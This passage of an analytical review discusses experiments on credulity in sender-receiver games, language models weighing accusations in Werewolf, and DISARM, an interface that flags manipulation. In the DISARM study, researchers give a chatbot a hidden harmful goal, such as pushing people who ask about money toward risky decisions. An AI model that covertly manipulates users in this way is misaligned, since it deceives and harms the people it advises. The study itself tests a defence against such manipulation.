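Lafky and colleagues conclude that strategic thinking is the main cause of the overcommunication. Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks, because a sender who sees Blue has the same interests as the receiver and loses nothing by telling the truth. Senders who saw Green said "Green" only 4% of the time, "Blue" 43% of the time and "Either" 53% of the time. Students may also have written about payoffs to persuade their teammate. The overcommunication did not appear in a second game, in which senders announced their own next move.

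### Believing "Blue" and misreading "Either"

In the same data, 62% of receivers chose X after "Blue", as if the message were certainly true. The state was Blue in 75% of these cases, so X was worth 0.75 × 80 + 0.25 × 10 = 62.5 on average, compared with 50 for Z. Believing "Blue" was therefore a good gamble, even though an equilibrium receiver would have ignored the message.

The mistake with the larger loss came after the message "Either". This message is never false, but senders who saw Blue almost always said so, and the state was Green in 92% of the cases in which senders said "Either". Choosing Y was therefore worth 0.92 × 80 + 0.08 × 10 = 74.4 points on average. About half of the receivers chose Z instead and gave up 24 points on average. They took the message literally and did not infer from its vagueness that the state was probably Green. A test of credulity that included only false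 statements would not detect this error.

Senders can also hide bad news by making a disclosure complicated. *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018) presents experimental evidence that senders do this when they have an incentive to obscure information. Receivers make much the same mistake as those who took "Either" at face value if they don't ask why the sender made the disclosure complicated.

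Lafky and colleagues also compared receivers' choices with their own stated beliefs about senders. About 60% of choices were the best response to those beliefs. Half of the rest treated the message as literally true, so in roughly a fifth of all choices, receivers trusted the message more than their own beliefs about the sender justified. This comparison comes close to measuring credulity directly, because it doesn't depend on whether receivers were right about the sender.

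### Deference to experts and random mistakes

Cai and Wang considered whether receivers follow messages just because the sender knows more than they do. In one session, they made the sender's information less reliable by adding a 10% chance that the sender saw a randomly drawn number instead of the true state. Receivers relied on messages about as much as in the main sessions, so Cai and Wang concluded that deference to experts was not an important reason why receivers followed messages. This was a mild test, since senders still had the correct number more than nine times in ten. The session also used a different payoff formula from the main sessions.

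Random mistakes are a more serious rival explanation. Cai and Wang fitted a *quantal response equilibrium*, a model in which players have correct beliefs about each other but sometimes choose badly, making a mistake less often the more points it would lose them. For the 31-round session, the model predicts that receivers earn 66.3 points, and they actually earned 65.7. It also accounts for much of the correlation between messages and actions, predicting 0.40 when the actual figure was 0.53.

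The model does much worse on the senders' payoffs, predicting 23.5 points when senders earned 37.4. Random mistakes by receivers would have hurt both sides, but their actual mistakes helped the senders. Together with the upward drift, this makes excess trust a better explanation than inattention alone.

Confusion probably still plays a part. In *Cheap Talk Games*, Taiwanese participants played both a five-state game and a simpler three-state version. Their play was closer to equilibrium in the simpler game, so some apparent trust may come from the difficulty of working out what to do.

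*Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* found that overcommunication persisted when senders could write freely instead of sending only numbers. Both senders and receivers gained from free text, but senders gained more.

### Language models that hear an accusation

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies language-model receivers using the party game Werewolf, in which villagers try to identify an opposing team of hidden wolves. The researchers had language models play 200 seven-player games and collected 1,224 messages in which one player voiced suspicion of another or accused them outright.

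They then gave the game history to other models, which took the position of a villager still in the game. Each model rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (certainly a villager) to +3 (certainly a wolf). After reading the accusation, it reported how much its beliefs had changed on a similar scale. The researchers tested 40 configurations of open-weight models, which anyone can download, with 1 billion to 120 billion parameters. They also ran a preliminary test on six commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

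The table shows how much more suspicious the models became of the accused player, depending on whether they had trusted the accuser beforehand:

| Models tested | Trusted villager accuses | Trusted wolf accuses | Distrusted villager accuses | Distrusted wolf accuses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 4 billion parameters | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| 30 billion or more | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.10 | −0.12 |
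| All 40 open-weight configurations | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Six commercial models | 0.63 | 0.81 | −0.46 | −0.62 |

On average, accusations from trusted villagers and trusted wolves moved the open-weight models' beliefs by the same amount. Whether the accusation was true made little difference. When a trusted wolf accused someone, suspicion rose by 0.89 if the accused was a wolf and by 0.97 if not.

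Yang and colleagues describe this as uncritical credulity toward trusted speakers, but equal shifts don't establish that the models trusted too much. A model that has mistaken a wolf for a villager has no reason to treat that player's accusation differently from a real villager's, unless the message itself contains a clue. The model made its mistake earlier, when it judged the wolf trustworthy. To find out whether a shift of 0.96 is excessive, researchers would need to know how often accusations from players the model trusted were true, and they would need the models' beliefs as probabilities rather than ratings.

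The results for distrusted accusers are better evidence of credulity. A wolf has a reason to accuse villagers, so an accusation from a suspected wolf deserves little weight. The smallest models nonetheless became more suspicious of the accused and less suspicious of the accuser. Models with at least 30 billion parameters resisted these accusations and became more suspicious of the wolves who made them.

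The commercial models did even better than the large open-weight models. They were better at identifying wolves before the accusation, and wolves' accusations persuaded them less, whether they trusted the accuser, distrusted them or were neutral. Across all levels of trust, a direct accusation from a villager raised their suspicion of the accused by 0.52, while one from a wolf lowered it by 0.13. But when they wrongly trusted a wolf, its accusation still raised their suspicion of the accused by 0.81. They could also be too skeptical. When they wrongly distrusted a villager, the villager's accusation made them less suspicious of the accused, although villagers' accusations are generally more reliable than wolves'.

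The researchers included each model's earlier ratings in the prompt and asked directly for the change, so the sizes of the shifts may partly reflect anchoring.

### Revealing a chatbot's hidden incentive

Participants in chatbot experiments often don't know that the chatbot has a hidden goal. If they trust it for that reason, they are uninformed rather than too trusting. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested how much of a chatbot's influence depends on this ignorance. They had 488 people in the United States ask for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal, adapted from the study by Shen and colleagues. For example, the chatbot might push someone who asked about managing money toward risky decisions.

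About half of the participants used an ordinary chat window. The others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative, and labeled manipulative replies from then on. Participants could open a reply to see the manipulative phrase, the tactic and the hidden incentive behind it.

Participants rated a statement related to their topic from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. In the ordinary chat, ratings moved 15.3 points toward the chatbot's goal on average. With DISARM they moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. Participants who used DISARM also trusted the chatbot's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the ordinary chat.

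The 12-point difference between the groups is more reliable than either shift alone. The researchers offered each participant the topics they had rated lowest for belief and confidence. Ratings that are unusually low partly by chance tend to rise the second time, even without a conversation. Some of the 15.3-point shift may therefore be noise, and so may some or all of the 3.3-point shift that remained with DISARM. The 3.3 points may also include influence from the three replies before the warning.

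Most of the chatbot's effect on beliefs therefore seems to have depended on people not knowing what it was doing, but two features of the study make this less certain. The chatbot was instructed to back off when a participant resisted, so people who saw the labels and pushed back may have faced a gentler advisor. Participants who had just read that the chatbot was manipulative could also guess that the researchers expected them to resist it.

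The study also had no honest chatbot, so it can't show whether the warning labels improved people's judgment or simply made them reject more advice. Adding an honest chatbot that sometimes received the same labels by mistake would help answer this. Such mistakes are likely in practice. The labels in the experiment came from the manipulative chatbot's own record of its planned tactics, which a real user's interface would not have. When Smith and colleagues used a language model to detect the tactics from the text, its labels agreed with those of human readers only slightly more than expected by chance.

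DISARM worked much better than the disclosure in the fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, probably because DISARM revealed what the chatbot was pushing for, while the investors never learned which fund the bank wanted to sell. But specific information is not always enough. In the e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people still chose a sponsored book when the books were labelled, perhaps because they had little to lose.

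People may also follow advice they don't believe. Smith and colleagues cite research by Sah, Loewenstein and Cain in which disclosure made people more likely to comply with advice they distrusted. An experiment that recorded only purchases would wrongly count receivers as too trusting when they bought because refusing would feel awkward.

Smith and colleagues also cite *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), in which Cain, Loewenstein and Moore found that disclosing a conflict of interest affected advisors' behavior as well as receivers'. An advisor who expects receivers to discount the advice has a reason to exaggerate more, and receivers who don't discount enough to make up for this can end up worse off than without the disclosure. The chatbot in the DISARM study had the same instructions whether or not participants saw the labels, so the experiment could not measure how advisors respond to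 disclosure.
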